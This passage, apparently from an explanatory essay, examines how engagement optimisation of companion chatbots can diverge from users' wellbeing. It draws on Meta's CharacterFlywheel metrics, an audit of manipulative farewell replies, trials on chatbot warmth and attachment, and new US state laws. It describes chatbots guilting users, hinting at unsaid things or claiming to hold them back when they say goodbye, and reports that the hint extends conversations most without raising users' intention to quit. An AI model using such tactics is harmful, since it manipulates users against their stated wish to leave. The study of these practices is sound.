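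Preference models also go out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of reply pairs from the latest batch in its training data, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. Guessing would give 50%. An old preference model is therefore a poor target for heavy optimisation.

After version 12, Meta adopted a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. It also treats a wide gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. The evidence for the exact ceiling is thin, since version 14 had the largest gain in breadth with a win rate of 68.1%, and version 11 did well at 66.5%. The gap looks like the better signal, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release. But only one release has failed, so neither rule has been tested much.

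The ceiling also applies to each release separately, not to the whole series. If eight successive versions each beat the one before 60% of the time, and the odds multiplied, the last would beat the original about 96% of the time. Meta relies on fresh data between releases to keep the preference model accurate as the changes accumulate.

### What the ceiling protects

The ceiling is meant to stop the preference model's scores from rising while engagement falls, but it does not protect users if engagement rises while they become worse off. Nie and colleagues count version 12 as a failure because people talked to it less, but the paper does not show whether it was worse for them. A chatbot that helped someone settle a quarrel with a friend in half as many messages could be counted as a failure for the same reason.

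The paper does measure some things that users probably care about. On user traffic, needless refusals fell from 48.8% of replies in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. Replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. New versions also had to pass safety checks before release.

But Nie and colleagues did not measure whether people felt less lonely, slept worse, saw their friends less or regretted the time they had spent. Their one-week tests could hardly have detected such slow changes. Even an apparent improvement can be ambiguous. The share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76.3% in version 4 to 94.9% in version 11. Most users would welcome this, but some of the preachy replies may have contained useful warnings.

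*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that an assistant's immediate appeal may conflict with its long-term effects in four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotional wellbeing, and people's sense of agency and identity. A company with millions of users could survey a random sample about these areas before and after several months with each version. This would take longer than a one-week test, but it would provide information about users' interests that breadth and depth cannot.

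### Keeping people from leaving

Goodbyes are a good place to look for a conflict between engagement and users' wishes, because the user has just said they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps and classified the replies, finding six manipulative tactics. The chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, acted hurt, pressed them with questions, ignored the goodbye or claimed to hold them back physically.

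Five of the apps used at least one of these tactics in 37.4% of their replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used them. GPT-4o played the user in the four exchanges before each goodbye, and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract describes them as "real farewells".

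The audit does not show whether engagement training caused this behaviour. Developers may have written it into the chatbot's instructions, and on some apps users create the characters. Chai had published its method of optimising for engagement two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, as instructed. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

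| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Claims to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity kept people talking after the hint, and anger led them to write more after all five tactics. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants wrote again. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, sometimes bluntly ("You can't stop me") and often politely.

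A model that predicts whether a user will write again within ten minutes would count all these replies as successes, and so would a depth measure based on messages. If someone usually sends 20 messages in a conversation and the hint worked every time, its extra 3.4 messages would raise depth by about 17%, which is close to Meta's best results. This calculation does not suggest that Meta's gains came from such tricks. De Freitas and colleagues did not test Meta's characters, and the *CharacterFlywheel* paper does not report how they respond to goodbyes. But the paper's engagement measures could not distinguish gains from such tricks from other gains.

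Tracking how many people quit might expose the clingy and coercive replies, which made people much more inclined to stop using the app. But it might not expose the hint, which kept people longest and did not significantly raise their intention to quit. In an experiment with another 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. A company that optimised for both long conversations and low cancellation rates would therefore have a reason to keep the hint.

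### Toy models of comfort without benefit

Two simulations show how training can widen the gap between engagement and benefit. In Adorno, Moharir and Kandala's *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, a poster at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, a simulated person's loneliness drifts over time. An agent can offer short-term comfort, but the harm from repeated comfort accumulates. The researchers compared agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing. Those trained on engagement learned to provide immediate relief without improving the underlying loneliness.

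*Machine Love* (2023) uses a grid world in which simulated people search for places that meet their needs. An algorithm redesigns the world to increase either engagement or flourishing. Optimising for engagement raises both at first, but the world then fills with places that strongly attract people looking for belonging and barely satisfy that need. When the algorithm optimises for flourishing, engagement also rises, because people spend less time wandering and more time meeting their needs.

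Both simulations have the conflict built in. Adorno and colleagues chose to make repeated comfort harmful, and the grid world allows places to be attractive without being satisfying. The simulations show what an optimiser would do if people worked this way, but studies of real users are needed to find out whether they do.

### Do people return to what they value?

The main argument for engagement as a target is that people choose how to spend their time and tend to spend it on things they value. A return visit is better evidence that a user values the chatbot than a thumbs-up, which takes almost no effort. Tricking users into returning is also harder than tricking them into sending a few extra messages, because people who felt trapped in a conversation can choose not to come back.

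Return visits and long conversations don't always go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of people who talked to Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, reports that the tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, while the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and at Chai both conversation length and retention rose. Still, it is a reason for a company that has to choose between them to prefer return visits.

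Some companion apps seem to help their users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also led by De Freitas, finds that AI companions can relieve loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of Flourish, loneliness fell faster over six weeks among people given the app than in the control group. Participants used it on 3.5 days a week on average, although the study required only two. The trial suggests that an app can do some good and attract regular use as a side effect, without manipulative goodbyes, but it doesn't show that a company should maximise engagement.

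A larger trial tested the defence more directly by separating how much people liked a chatbot from how much they wanted it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking.

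At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Participants never found the warmer versions more helpful. But over the month they became sadder about parting from the chatbot, especially if it was a warmer version. The warmer versions also left them more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A month with a warmer version made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health.

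The average combines several patterns. Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of participants, as we would expect if the defence were right, but 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more developed this second pattern. The trial measured wanting as sadness at parting, and participants had agreed to daily sessions, so it does not show how often they would have returned by choice. Still, it suggests that a high return rate could come from both people who value the chatbot and people who are tiring of it but find it hard to give up.

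The chatbot's appeal and users' attachment to it both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, slightly above that of the typical model released in 2025. Optimising for engagement may therefore produce a chatbot that seems pleasantly friendly, which would be harder to recognise as a problem than one that begs people to stay.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower wellbeing, but the effects were small. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively went with spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, which corresponded to wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

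The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. People may turn to chatbots because they already see less of their friends. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, although the researchers adjusted for differences between those who did and those who didn't.

People who used Character.AI heavily at the first survey were more likely to be using it a year later, but people who had come mainly for companionship were not. Retention in this group therefore seems to reflect how established the habit was more than what people were looking for. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) points out that retention targets reward continued use even when someone would be better off with less, so a person who no longer needs a companion chatbot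 because they have made friends counts as a loss.

### Laws on engagement-seeking design

Lawmakers in the United States have begun to restrict some of these practices, mainly to protect minors. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, 16 states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of that year. Most state proposals include limits on unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors. California's law, passed in 2025, also requires reminders every three hours for minors to take a break. JCOTS recommends that Virginia go further and ban designs that make it harder for users of any age to leave a chat than to stay. Such a rule could cover the manipulative goodbyes, but a general increase in how engaging a chatbot is would be much harder to regulate. The commission acknowledges that there is still little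 evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but recommends acting while researchers gather more.
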